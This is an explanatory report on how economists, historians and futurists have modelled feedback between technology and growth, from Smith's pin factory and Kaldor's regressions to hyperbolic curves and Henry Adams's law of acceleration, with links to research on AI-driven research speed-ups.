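# Feedback between technology and economic growth: how economists, historians and futurists modelled it before and after the idea of an AI takeoff

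## Kinds of growth and kinds of feedback

Technology raises economic output, and a larger economy can in turn advance technology further by supporting more inventors, giving them bigger markets and paying for better equipment. This is a feedback loop, a process whose result strengthens or weakens its own cause. Adam Smith described one in *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. Economists, historians and futurists have since described many others, some in words and some as equations that they fitted to thousands of years of data. Several of those equations now appear, with the letters changed, in research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up its own development.

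These authors mostly disagree about whether growth holds steady, speeds up or dies away once a feedback loop is running. A little mathematics distinguishes the three cases.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a period, as a percentage of its starting size. An economy that goes from 100 to 103 in a year has grown by 3%. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. The usual shortcut for estimating it, which the economist Paul Romer gives in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, is to divide 72 by the percentage growth rate. Income per person in India grew by 1.8% a year between 1950 and 1975, which gives a doubling time of 40 years. In China it grew by almost 6% a year between 1975 and 2000, which gives a doubling time of 12 years. At China's rate, income would grow about eightfold in the 40 years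 it takes to double at India's.

In this report, exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, however low, so the doubling time stays fixed. It does not simply mean very fast growth, as it often does in everyday speech.

### One rule, several curves

Write $y$ for the size of whatever is growing, say a population, an economy or a stock of knowledge. Most of the curves in this history come from one rule:

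$$\text{growth rate of } y = s\,y^{B}$$

The constant $s$ sets the pace, and $B$ sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. The economist David Roodman uses this form of the rule in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and traces it to a 1960 paper on world population, the source of the "doomsday equation".

If $B$ is zero, the growth rate is $s$ whether $y$ is large or small, and growth is exponential. If $B$ is negative, the growth rate falls as $y$ gets bigger. (At $B = -1$, $y$ increases by the same amount every year, which gives a straight line.) If $B$ is positive, the growth rate rises as $y$ gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic.

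Take a quantity that starts at 100 and grows at 1% a year. With $B = 0$ the rate stays at 1%, and with continuous compounding $y$ is about 272 after 100 years. The doubling time is 69 years at the start and still 69 years at the end. Now set $B = 1$ and $s = 0.0001$. The starting rate is again 1%, but it is now proportional to $y$, and the solution is

$$y = \frac{100}{1 - 0.01t}$$

where $t$ is the number of years. This gives 200 at year 50. By then the growth rate has reached 2%, so the next doubling takes half as long and $y$ is 400 at year 75. It is 800 at year 87.5. The doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, and those intervals add up to exactly 100 years however many of them there are. At year 100 the formula divides by zero and $y$ is infinite. That date is the curve's finite-time singularity.

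For any positive $B$, the singularity arrives after 1/($B$ × the starting growth rate) years. If growth starts at 1% a year, the singularity is 200 years away with $B = 0.5$ and 1,000 years away with $B = 0.1$. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), by the geophysicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, stresses that any positive power of size, however small, produces an infinity at some date.

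Double exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially with time, lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The rule produces it when $B$ is zero and $s$ grows by a fixed percentage each year. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same kind of curve from a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of $y$, which is a much weaker response to size than any positive power. If $s$ starts at 1% and grows by 1% a year, each doubling of $y$ adds about 0.7 of a percentage point to the growth rate, whereas in the hyperbolic example each doubling of $y$ doubles the growth rate. Double exponential growth eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but $y$ remains finite at every date.

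With $s$ and $B$ fixed, the rule implies that any accelerating growth ends in a singularity, so a researcher who assumes the rule will read any acceleration in the data as hyperbolic growth. Ord's counterexample is a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Its growth is accelerating, but if the pattern continues, it never reaches a singularity.

The logistic curve adds a ceiling to exponential growth. Its growth rate is the exponential's constant rate multiplied by $(1 - y/K)$, where $K$ is the highest level $y$ can reach. While $y$ is small compared with $K$, this factor is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As $y$ approaches $K$, the growth rate falls towards zero, so the full curve is S-shaped.

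The table runs all four curves from a starting value of 100 and a pace of 1%. (The ceiling cuts the logistic's opening growth rate slightly, to 0.9%.)

| Year | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 155 | 165 | 191 | 200 |
| 75 | 190 | 212 | 306 | 400 |
| 87.5 | 210 | 240 | 405 | 800 |
| 99 | 230 | 269 | 543 | 10,000 |
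| 100 | 232 | 272 | 557 | infinite |
| 200 | 451 | 739 | about 59,500 | no value |

At year 50 the four values still lie between 155 and 200. An observer at that point would struggle to tell which curve growth was following if the data were rough, and estimates of ancient populations are very rough.

A real series can also shift from one type of growth to another, and no single curve in the table describes the whole history of human population. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists five successive doublings, from about 200 million people in the year 0 to about 6.4 billion in 2000. They took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, which is faster than exponential growth. But the annual growth rate peaked at 2.2% in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed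 over time?* (2023), and UN projections imply that the doubling to 10.4 billion in the 2080s will have taken about a century.

### What an infinity in a model means

Exponential growth also passes every limit if it goes on long enough. Robert Solow, whose growth model dominated economics from the 1950s, joked that saying a quantity will eventually pass any stated bound is quite different from saying it will do so "before Christmas". Roodman (2020) repeats the joke in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* because his own hyperbolic fit to world output has this defect, passing every bound by a fixed date.

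Few if any of the people who fit hyperbolas expect an infinite population or an infinite economy. They think something missing from the equation must take over before the date of the singularity. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Roodman compares such models to classical physics, whose equations work well at ordinary speeds but become inaccurate near the speed of light. Similarly, a model that predicts an infinity is inaccurate outside some range but may still be good within it.

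The range can be wide. Suppose the hyperbola in the worked example faced a ceiling of 20,000. The formula would still describe growth well until around year 95, when $y$ would have grown about twentyfold. Ord argues that hyperbolic models in general can be useful in this way, just as an exponential is useful for the early part of a logistic curve even though it fails later.

This defence is reasonable, but the equation does not show what will stop the growth or whether growth will level off gently or collapse. The break can also come long before the singular date.

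### Why ideas can make growth speed up

Economists most often attribute a positive $B$ to increasing returns, which means that doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

Ordinary production gives no obvious reason to expect this. The economist Charles Jones gives the standard argument in *Paul Romer* (2019), a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize. A company can double the output of a computer factory by building an identical one across the street and staffing it with equivalent workers. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, so production has constant returns. But the company doesn't have to invent the computer again, because the second factory can use the same design at the same time without taking anything from the first. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry.

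Romer's example is the lid on a takeaway coffee. As recently as 1995, most coffee shops needed different lids for small, medium and large cups. Then a change in the shape of the cups let one lid fit all three, which saved storage space and time at the counter. An owner who opens a second shop has to pay for another counter, another coffee machine and more staff, but she can reuse the idea of the single lid at no extra cost, and every other coffee shop in the world can use it at the same time.

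Let $A$ stand for ideas, $X$ for all other inputs, and $F(A, X)$ for the output they produce together. Copying a factory doubles output using the same ideas, so $F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)$. If better ideas raise output at all, doubling both $A$ and $X$ must more than double it. Jones concludes that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per person, because one more computer makes one worker more productive, while a new spreadsheet program can do so for any number of workers.

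Roodman uses simple arithmetic to show how this makes growth accelerate. An economy starts with 1 unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces 1 unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment raises every input to 2. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation each input gains 4 units instead of 1 and reaches 6, so output is 6 × 6 = 36. A generation later each input reaches 42, and output is 42 × 42 = 1,764. Output has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. If technology stays at 1, output instead goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth.

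The example assumes that a unit of output always produces the same amount of new technology. If ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the acceleration weakens and can disappear.

### The loops in this history

Four loops recur in the literature, often in combination:

- Market size and specialisation: a larger market lets workers and firms specialise, which raises output per worker, and the higher incomes enlarge the market again.
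- Experience and cost: manufacturers learn by producing, so prices fall and new buyers appear, as with solar panels, whose price fell by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity in the four decades that Our World in Data's *Learning curves* covers.
- Population and ideas: more people come up with more ideas, and better techniques feed more people.
- Machines that improve machines: engineers use computers to design better computers, and in the extreme version, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, the machines do the designing.

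### Strength and delay

People who predict an AI takeoff argue that once AI systems do much of AI research, each generation of systems will help build a better one sooner, so that AI capabilities, or the economy as a whole, will grow much faster than before. Whether this feedback loop leads to explosive growth depends on how strong it is and how long its delays are.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, states that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the feedback loop as already present, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. It leaves open whether the loop will become strong enough to keep accelerating progress without growth in computing power or human staff.

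Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill offer a way to measure the strength of any loop. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input. Inputs then grow by 2 units, or 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units, so output must also have doubled, to 40, to keep the growth rate the same. Growth accelerates ($B$ is positive) if output has more than doubled, and slows if it has less than doubled. When several loops run together, their strengths combine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops in its model are jointly strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

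Ord calls the delay in a feedback loop, the time it takes to go round once, its generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. When a microphone howls because it is too near its loudspeaker, the generation time is a fraction of a second, so the sound seems to swell smoothly. The generation time is much longer for loops that involve training a new AI model, which takes months, or building a new kind of chip factory, which takes years.

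The hyperbola in the worked example assumes that every gain raises the growth rate immediately. If the gains feed back only once every ten years, with the same $s$ and $B$, $y$ is about 613 at year 100 instead of infinite. Ord proves that a loop cannot produce a singularity if its generation time is fixed or never falls below some minimum, however much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. A singularity requires rounds that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a different model to reach a related conclusion, that beyond a certain point more research effort cannot make an amplifying loop run faster unless the development cycle gets shorter.

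Growth can still be fast when the infinity is ruled out. With its ten-year delay, the quantity in the example passes 1.6 million by year 150.

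## Markets and machines, from Adam Smith to Nicholas Kaldor (1776 to the 1970s)

The loop between market size and specialisation is the oldest of the four, and Adam Smith described most of its steps in 1776. Two centuries later, economists working in his tradition had reduced those steps to two equations and could use these to work out whether growth would settle down or keep speeding up.

### Smith's pins and nails

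In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith estimated that an untrained man working alone could make perhaps one pin a day and certainly not 20. Pin factories divided the work into about 18 operations, such as drawing, straightening and cutting the wire. Smith had seen a small, badly equipped factory where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day. That was 4,800 per man, at least 240 times what an untrained man could make alone.

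Smith gave three reasons for the gain. Practice makes workers quicker. A blacksmith who had never made nails might make 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, while boys who had done no other work made over 2,300. Workers also stop losing time switching between tasks. Finally, specialisation leads to new machines, because people who spend all day on one operation look for easier ways to do it.

Smith's example of such an invention came from a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string to the valve so that the engine would work it while he played. In a note to the chapter, an editor calls the story largely mythical and traces it to a misreading of a book from 1744. But that book also credits a boy who attended an engine, Humphry Potter, with improving it. He added a catch that raised the engine's speed from at most ten strokes a minute to 15 or 16.

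Smith credited improvements in machines to machine-makers and "philosophers" as well as workmen. Machine-makers contributed once making machines had become a trade of its own. Philosophers, whose job was to observe, could combine ideas from distant fields. He added that science divides into specialities like any other trade and produces more as a result.

The number of customers limits how far labour can be divided. In his third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Smith imagined a nailer in the remote Scottish Highlands. Working 300 days a year at 1,000 nails a day, he would make 300,000 nails, but his neighbours would not buy even 1,000 of them. Nobody there could live by making nails alone, so the country blacksmith did every kind of ironwork.

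Cheap transport enlarges the market. Smith wrote that a ship with a crew of six or eight could carry as much between London and Edinburgh's port, in about the same time, as 50 wagons with 100 men and 400 horses. He probably exaggerated, since a later editor of his book put the load of such a wagon at eight tons, twice Smith's figure, though roads had improved by then. Because water transport was cheaper, Smith expected industry to develop first on coasts and navigable rivers, and he explained the early wealth of Egypt, Bengal and eastern China in this way.

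Smith described all the parts of a feedback loop. He wrote that an inland district's market depends on how rich and populous the surrounding country is, and that trade between London and Calcutta encouraged industry in both cities. But he gave no rule for how fast the process would run, and the limits in his examples are mostly geographical.

### Marx on machines built by machines

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx described a loop within the machine industry. Craftsmen built the machines for the first factories by hand. This made the machines expensive, and output could grow only as fast as the number of people with the almost artistic skill to build them. Hand work was also too inaccurate for the larger machines. Marx thought the old workshops could never have produced a modern power loom or hydraulic press.

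Engineers overcame this obstacle by using machines to build machines. The steam engine supplied the force. The slide rest, which Henry Maudslay introduced in the first decade of the 19th century, made the work accurate by holding and guiding the cutting tool in place of the worker's hand. Steam engines then drove the huge drills that bored the cylinders of other large steam engines.

Machines built by other machines cost less for the work they could do, so it became profitable to use them in more trades. Marx pointed out that a machine saves labour only if building it takes less labour than it replaces. Employers apply a stricter test, because they compare the machine's price with the wages it would save. English employers did not adopt an American stone-breaking machine because they paid stone-breakers so little. Low wages can therefore interrupt the feedback loop even when the technology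 works.

The changes also spread between industries. Mechanical spinning produced more yarn than hand weavers could use, which made mechanical weaving necessary, and the two together forced changes in bleaching, printing and dyeing. Spinners needed more raw cotton, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin allowed one person to clean 100 pounds a day instead of one pound. Factories trading worldwide needed railways and steamships, and engineers had to build larger machines to forge and cut the iron for them.

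Marx did not derive a rate of growth from this. He was mainly interested in how employers used machinery to get more profit from each working day, and most of his chapter is about the effects on workers. In his account, machines shaped parts to designs that people had drawn, whereas the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good imagined a century later requires machines to do the designing as well.

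### Young closes the loop

The American economist Allyn Young took Smith's theorem about the extent of the market and asked what determines that extent. Young (1928), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress*, began by correcting Smith on machinery. He thought it mattered little whether specialised workers were good inventors, because dividing a complicated job into simple steps makes some of the steps suitable for machines.

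A machine is worth its cost only if it is used enough. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to fill a factory with special presses and conveyors to build 100 cars. The same is true of the equipment used to make those machines. Economists call production through such intermediate steps "roundabout", and Young thought most of the gains from a large market came from producing this way.

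A market is large if its customers can buy a lot, which they can do only if they produce a lot. Demand for a single industry's output comes from outside that industry, but for the economy as a whole, the size of the market is the volume of production. Smith's theorem then becomes "the division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour".

Young insisted that this was more than a tautology. Suppose weavers find a cheaper way to make cloth and produce more of it. They have more to exchange for bread, tools and houses, so the makers of those goods have a larger market. Some of those makers reach a scale at which special equipment pays for itself. Their output rises, and the market for cloth grows because they have more to exchange for it. The economist Sandilands (2000) summarizes Young's message as the idea that growth is itself a major source of further growth.

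Much of the gain does not appear in any one firm's accounts. By Young's time, early printers had given way to many separate industries that made wood pulp, paper, ink, type metal, type and printing machinery. Only the trade as a whole could have justified a factory for paper-making equipment. Young therefore rejected the common belief that increasing returns must lead to monopoly, because the economy can have increasing returns while each firm stays fairly small.

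He also thought the loop could run with a constant population and no new science, as long as returns kept increasing and demand was elastic, by which he meant that when one industry produces more, other people offer more of their own goods in exchange. He was more cautious in his mathematical note, which has only two goods. There, if nothing else changes, the gains from moving between them eventually run out and progress stops, though new discoveries or natural resources can start it again.

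Young had no statistics to show how strong the loop was. His main evidence was the high productivity of American industry. He found no proof that American managers were better than British ones, and suggested that the most important factor after natural resources was the size of the domestic market, which had no internal tariffs.

### Rostow's take-off

Young described a process already under way, and the American economic historian Walt Rostow tried to identify when it starts. His article *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth* (1956, reprinted in 1971) proposed that a country's economy changes decisively over two or three decades, which he called the take-off, and that growth is afterwards "more or less automatic".

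*The Stages of Economic Growth* (Rostow 1960) divides economic development into five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, maturity and mass consumption. During take-off, new industries make large profits and reinvest much of them. Their factories need workers, services and supplies, so towns grow and other manufacturers expand. Incomes rise among people who save a lot, and their savings pay for more investment.

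Rostow's best-known test for a take-off was a rise in investment from about 5% of national income to 10% or more. He assumed that an economy needs about 3.5 units of new capital to produce one extra unit of output a year. Investing 5% of income then makes output grow by about 1.4% a year, roughly as fast as a population growing at 1% to 1.5%, so income per person barely rises. Investing 10% makes output grow by about 2.9% a year, fast enough for income per person to rise steadily.

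In this arithmetic, the growth rate rises once, along with the investment share, and then stays at the new level, so the economy moves from one exponential path to a steeper one. People who predict an AI takeoff often expect growth to keep accelerating instead.

Rostow's claim that the change happens within two or three decades was one that statisticians could check, and Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, did so. Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, set Kuznets's figures for net investment beside Rostow's dates:

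| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 4% in 1700–40, 5.5% in 1740–70, 6.5% in 1770–1800, 10% only in the 1860s |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in 1851–60, 11.6% in 1871–80 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | about 5.5% in the 1860s, 10% only in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96, 10% only after the Second World War |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | rose much as Rostow's theory implies |
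| Argentina | from 1935 | well above 10% for most of 1900–30, below it in the 1930s |

Canada fits Rostow's account. In Britain, the investment share took about a century to rise as much as Rostow thought it had in 20 years, and Argentina passed the threshold decades before the date he gave for its take-off. The early figures are rough (those for Britain before 1800 cover only England and Wales), and the American series begins after Rostow's take-off there had ended. Kuznets called the evidence inconclusive, though he saw nothing in it to support a distinct take-off stage.

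Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, also objected that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds. If much of what happens in a take-off also happens in the stages before and after it, historians cannot agree on when one began, even with better data.

Later estimates for Britain, Rostow's first and clearest case, have strengthened the criticism. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, put the growth of output per person at 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and 0.48% between 1700 and 1870. The doubling time fell from about 550 years to about 150, but 0.48% is still slow by modern standards.

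The new investment figures agree with Kuznets's. In *Capital and economic growth in Britain, 1270–1870*, published by VoxEU, the economic historians Broadberry and de Pleijt estimate that domestic investment barely reached 10% of output by the 1860s, and that the share rose much more gradually than Rostow had suggested. They also find that efficiency gains raised output per head more than extra capital did. So the investment share rose too slowly to mark a take-off, and it was probably the wrong thing to measure.

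Many economists of the 1950s shared Rostow's emphasis on investment. Boianovsky, a historian of economic thought, quotes Robert Solow's remark that the growth models of the time tempted people into a "mechanical belief" that doubling the investment share would double long-run growth.

Rostow (1959) offered a partial defence in an article also called *The Stages of Economic Growth*. He conceded that defining the take-off by a 10% investment share was "essentially tautological", and put more weight on a few leading sectors, such as cotton in Britain and railways in the United States. A leading sector can boom without much effect on national statistics. An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and grows by 10% a year adds only 0.2 of a percentage point to national growth. Rostow also expected every sector to slow down as it aged, so steady growth required a succession of new ones, with steel,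 chemicals and electricity taking over from railways. This is more plausible than a sudden jump in investment, but it makes growth look much less automatic.

### Myrdal and the widening gap

Rostow's stages imply that poor countries will follow the same route as rich ones, only later. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal thought feedback could just as easily keep them poor. In *Economic Theory and Underdeveloped Regions* (1957), he called this process circular and cumulative causation.

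One of Myrdal's examples is a town whose main factory burns down. The company does not rebuild, so its workers lose their incomes and spend less in the shops, which then dismiss staff too. The town now has fewer taxpayers and may have to raise its tax rate, which gives the remaining businesses a reason to leave. A new factory would set off the same chain in the other direction. Myrdal argued that nothing in the process automatically returns the town to where it began.

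Myrdal distinguished "backwash" effects from "spread" effects between regions. Backwash occurs when a growing region attracts young workers and capital from its neighbours, and its cheaper goods drive their firms out of business. Spread occurs when the growing region buys its neighbours' food and raw materials and passes on its techniques. The gap between the regions widens if backwash is stronger, and Myrdal thought it usually was in poor countries.

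His account explains how an early lead can last, but he gave no numbers for the two effects, and without them nobody can tell whether a gap will grow forever or settle at some size.

### Verdoorn's law and Kaldor's regression

In 1949 the Dutch economist Petrus Johannes Verdoorn reported that each extra percentage point of growth in manufacturing output came with a little under half a percentage point of extra growth in output per worker.

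Nicholas Kaldor, a Hungarian-born economist who had attended Young's lectures in London, made this the centre of a theory of growth. In his 1966 lecture *Causes of the Slow Rate of Economic Growth of the United Kingdom*, he compared manufacturing in 12 industrial countries between the early 1950s and the early 1960s. Writing $p$ for the annual growth of output per worker and $g$ for the annual growth of output, both in per cent, he obtained

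$$p = 1.035 + 0.484\,g$$

A country whose manufacturing output grew by 3% a year would have productivity growth of about 2.5%, and one whose output grew by 10% would have about 5.9%. Differences in output growth accounted for about 83% of the variation in productivity growth. Kaldor attributed this relationship to Young's increasing returns. Larger output allowed finer specialisation and better equipment, and firms also learned by producing.

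But the causation could run the other way, because faster productivity growth lowers prices and raises sales, and so can cause faster output growth. Output growth is also roughly the sum of productivity growth and employment growth, so an equation relating productivity growth to output growth has productivity on both sides. Suppose employment grows by 1% a year in two countries. One adopts foreign techniques quickly and raises productivity by 6% a year, so its output grows by 7%. The other raises productivity by 2%, so its output grows by 3%. Across the two countries, each extra percentage point of output growth goes with an extra point of productivity growth, even though output has had no effect on productivity.

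The British economist Robert Rowthorn raised a related objection in *What Remains of Kaldor's Law?* (1975). Kaldor had argued in 1966 that British manufacturing grew slowly because it was short of labour. Rowthorn replied that, if so, employment growth caused output growth, and the proper test was whether productivity grew faster where employment grew faster. Among the 12 countries in Kaldor's sample, that relationship was not significant once Japan was excluded.

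Kaldor answered in the same year that he no longer believed in the labour shortage. He now held that demand, above all for exports, determined how fast manufacturing grew, in which case output growth does belong on the right-hand side of the equation. His position is consistent, but the regression cannot establish it. Output and productivity are strongly correlated, and how much of the correlation one attributes to increasing returns depends on what one already believes about the causes of output growth.

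### How strong the loop has to be

In a 1970 lecture on regional policy, Kaldor combined Verdoorn's law with Myrdal's cumulative causation. When a region's output grows quickly, so does its productivity. If wages rise at about the same pace everywhere, the region's costs fall relative to its rivals', so it exports more and its output grows faster still.

Robert Dixon and Anthony Thirlwall turned this into a formal model in 1975. Reduced to essentials, it has two equations:

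$$p = a + \lambda g \qquad\qquad g = \gamma(c + p)$$

The first is Verdoorn's law. Productivity growth has a part $a$ that would happen anyway and a part that depends on output growth, with $\lambda$ (Verdoorn's coefficient) setting how much. In the second, output growth depends on productivity growth, which makes exports cheaper, and on $c$, which stands for everything else that helps sales, such as rising incomes abroad. The constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly output responds. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

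$$g = \frac{\gamma(a + c)}{1 - \gamma\lambda}$$

Let $a$ and $c$ both be 1%, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1.2$. The top of the fraction is 2.4% and the bottom is 0.4, so output grows by 6% a year and productivity by 4%. If productivity did not respond to output ($\lambda = 0$), output would grow by only 2.4% a year, so the feedback multiplies output growth by 2.5.

In this range, the loop only amplifies growth that starts elsewhere, in foreign demand or in technical progress that the model does not explain. If $a + c$ is zero, the formula gives no growth.

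The amplification also explains how regions diverge. Suppose a second region is identical except that $a$ is 0.5% instead of 1%. It grows by 4.5% a year, so a half-point difference in underlying technical progress produces a 1.5-point gap in growth. That gap stays constant, but the first region's output doubles relative to the second's in about 48 years.

The formula gives the growth rate at which the economy settles. To see whether it settles at all, let productivity respond to the previous period's output growth:

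$$g_t = \gamma(a + c) + \gamma\lambda\,g_{t-1}$$

The product $\gamma\lambda$ measures the strength of the loop. It is the share of any extra growth that comes back one period later, 0.6 in the example. An economy that starts at 2% grows by 3.6% in the next period, then by 4.56% and 5.14%, and the gap to 6% shrinks by two-fifths each period.

If the strength is above one, each extra point of growth brings back more than a point. With $\gamma = 2.2$ the strength is 1.1, and growth rises without limit:

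| Period | Strength 0.6 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 6% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 10% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 14% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 22% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 42% | 75.3% |
| 20 | 6.0% | 82% | 265.5% |

In the last column the growth rate follows

$$g_t = 46 \times 1.1^t - 44$$

Apart from the constant, the growth rate rises exponentially with time, so output follows a double exponential. The earlier formula gives −44% here, but growth moves away from that rate, so the formula no longer predicts where the economy will end up. When the strength is exactly one, the growth rate rises by the same four points every period, as in Ord's counterexample, where growth accelerates without ever reaching a singularity.

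None of the three paths reaches infinity at a finite date. By period 100 the growth rate in the last column is over 600,000% per period, which is absurd for a real economy, but output is still finite because it has grown in 100 finite steps. Hyperbolic growth requires a growth rate that depends on the *size* of output, while Verdoorn's law links productivity growth to the *growth* of output. The fixed lag would rule out a singularity anyway, by Ord's argument about generation times.

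Dixon and Thirlwall thought a strength above one was unlikely. With Verdoorn's coefficient at about 0.5, that would require $\gamma$ to be greater than 2. They expected regions to settle into lasting differences in growth rates, a milder outcome than Myrdal's language suggests.

### Buyers, trade and time

The model treats $\gamma$ as a constant, but Young's argument gives reasons to doubt that it would stay high during a boom. Once people have all the nails they want, making nails cheaper hardly raises sales. Young thought that many industries reach this point quickly, though the labour and capital they no longer need can move to other industries. A loop that depends on falling prices therefore needs a supply of new products whose sales still rise as they get cheaper. Rostow's succession of leading sectors has the same basis, because he thought that a sector leads partly because demand for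 its goods rises strongly as prices fall or incomes grow.

Trade sets another limit, because one country's exports are another's imports. A region can grow by taking customers from its rivals, but not all regions can do so at once, so a value of $\gamma$ that comes from export competition cannot apply to the whole world. Even a single successful exporter has to pay for the extra imports it buys as its income rises. Thirlwall showed in 1979 that, if relative prices stay the same and a country cannot borrow indefinitely, its growth cannot for long exceed its export growth divided by the percentage rise in its imports for each 1% rise in income. If exports grow by 6% a year and each 1% rise in income raises imports by 2%, the economy can sustain growth of only 3% a year.

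Each round also takes time. Young thought that even an "industrial dictator" with perfect foresight could not fit half a century of ordinary progress into a few years. Workers have to learn new trades and often move, breaking up settled communities. Firms have to build up capital out of current output, and doing this faster costs more. Some improvements are so expensive initially that nobody attempts them until the market has grown enough to promise a return. These delays determine the length of a period, which the algebra leaves open. At a loop strength of 0.6, growth rises from 2% to just over 5% in three periods. That takes three years if firms can reorganise in a year, but it may take two generations if they need new towns, railways and a newly trained workforce.

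## The first curves of accelerating progress (1904 to 1963)

Economists from Smith to Kaldor explained how growth could feed on itself, but none of them drew a curve of progress across the centuries and extended it to a future date. The American historian Henry Adams tried this in the 1900s. Over the next 60 years sociologists, a philosopher, an ecologist and a historian of science also drew curves, some showing a single acceleration and others a series of S-shaped curves that each level off.

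### Henry Adams's coal curve

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams used coal to measure progress. He estimated that the power the world got from coal doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, as miners dug more coal and engines got three or four times as much power from each ton. Six doublings make a 64-fold rise in power, so the tonnage must have grown 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

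Adams checked his figure against steamships. In 1905 anyone could buy passage on a 30,000-horsepower ship. Halving that power for every ten years back to 1835 gave him 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough, though he gave no measured figure for a ship of that date.

A fixed ten-year doubling time is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration in Adams's title comes from the centuries before 1800, for which he had no data. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the 18th century and, to save trouble, carried the same rate back to 1400. He admitted that at this point "theory may assume what it likes".

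Adams explained the acceleration by a feedback loop between discoveries and researchers. New forces such as steam and electricity attracted people to study them, and those people found more forces. He thought the number of such people had risen from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. He compared the process to a comet speeding up as it falls towards the sun.

He predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. At his rate of growth, the world would have had about 1,000 times as much power in 2000 as in 1900. But world energy use from all sources rose only about tenfold over the century, and better engines make up little of the difference.

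### History by square roots

Five years later Adams proposed a more exact rule in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of a phase from chemistry, where water changes suddenly into steam. He suggested that human thought had changed just as suddenly around 1600, when Galileo and Bacon turned it from religion to mechanics, and was changing again as physicists learned to think about electricity.

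Adams assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before. He turned this into a rule about time, in which each phase lasts for the square root of the length of the previous one:

| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | √300, which Adams rounded to 17.5 | 1917 |
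| Ethereal | √17.5, or about 4 | 1921 |

Adams calculated that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He did not know what would follow, and allowed for both a long standstill and human control of cosmic forces. He also tried extending the mechanical phase to 2000, in which case the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half years, ending around 2025.

The rule is mathematically flawed because its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase should last 60 months, or five years, instead of 17. Measured in centuries, it should last 173 years. The rule also produces no final date, because the phases after the ethereal one last about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, approaching one year but never falling below it. Adams stopped at the fourth phase, which he had named after the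 ether, an invisible medium that physicists were abandoning by 1921.

### Inventions from inventions

The American sociologist William Ogburn offered a more useful mechanism in 1922. Most inventions combine things that already exist. The telegraph, for example, combined electricity, coils, batteries and circuits. Nobody could have invented the streetcar during the last ice age, however badly people needed transport. Ogburn concluded that a larger stock of inventions leads to more new ones. Tools wear out, but people pass on the knowledge of how to make them, so the stock grows.

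He compared this with compound interest. If new inventions are proportional to the existing stock, the stock grows exponentially. Ogburn thought the real curve was more irregular, because people lose some techniques and inventions differ greatly in what they make possible (steam power led to far more than the turbine did). He expected a burst of invention after each fundamental discovery, followed by a quieter period, although adding up many fields might smooth the total.

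Ogburn also saw reasons for the growth rate to rise. A bigger population has more inventive people in it, and a bigger stock of inventions might let each of them work faster. He thought biology was a poor explanation for the acceleration, since human skeletons had hardly changed since the last ice age, though he conceded that skeletons are weak evidence of mental ability.
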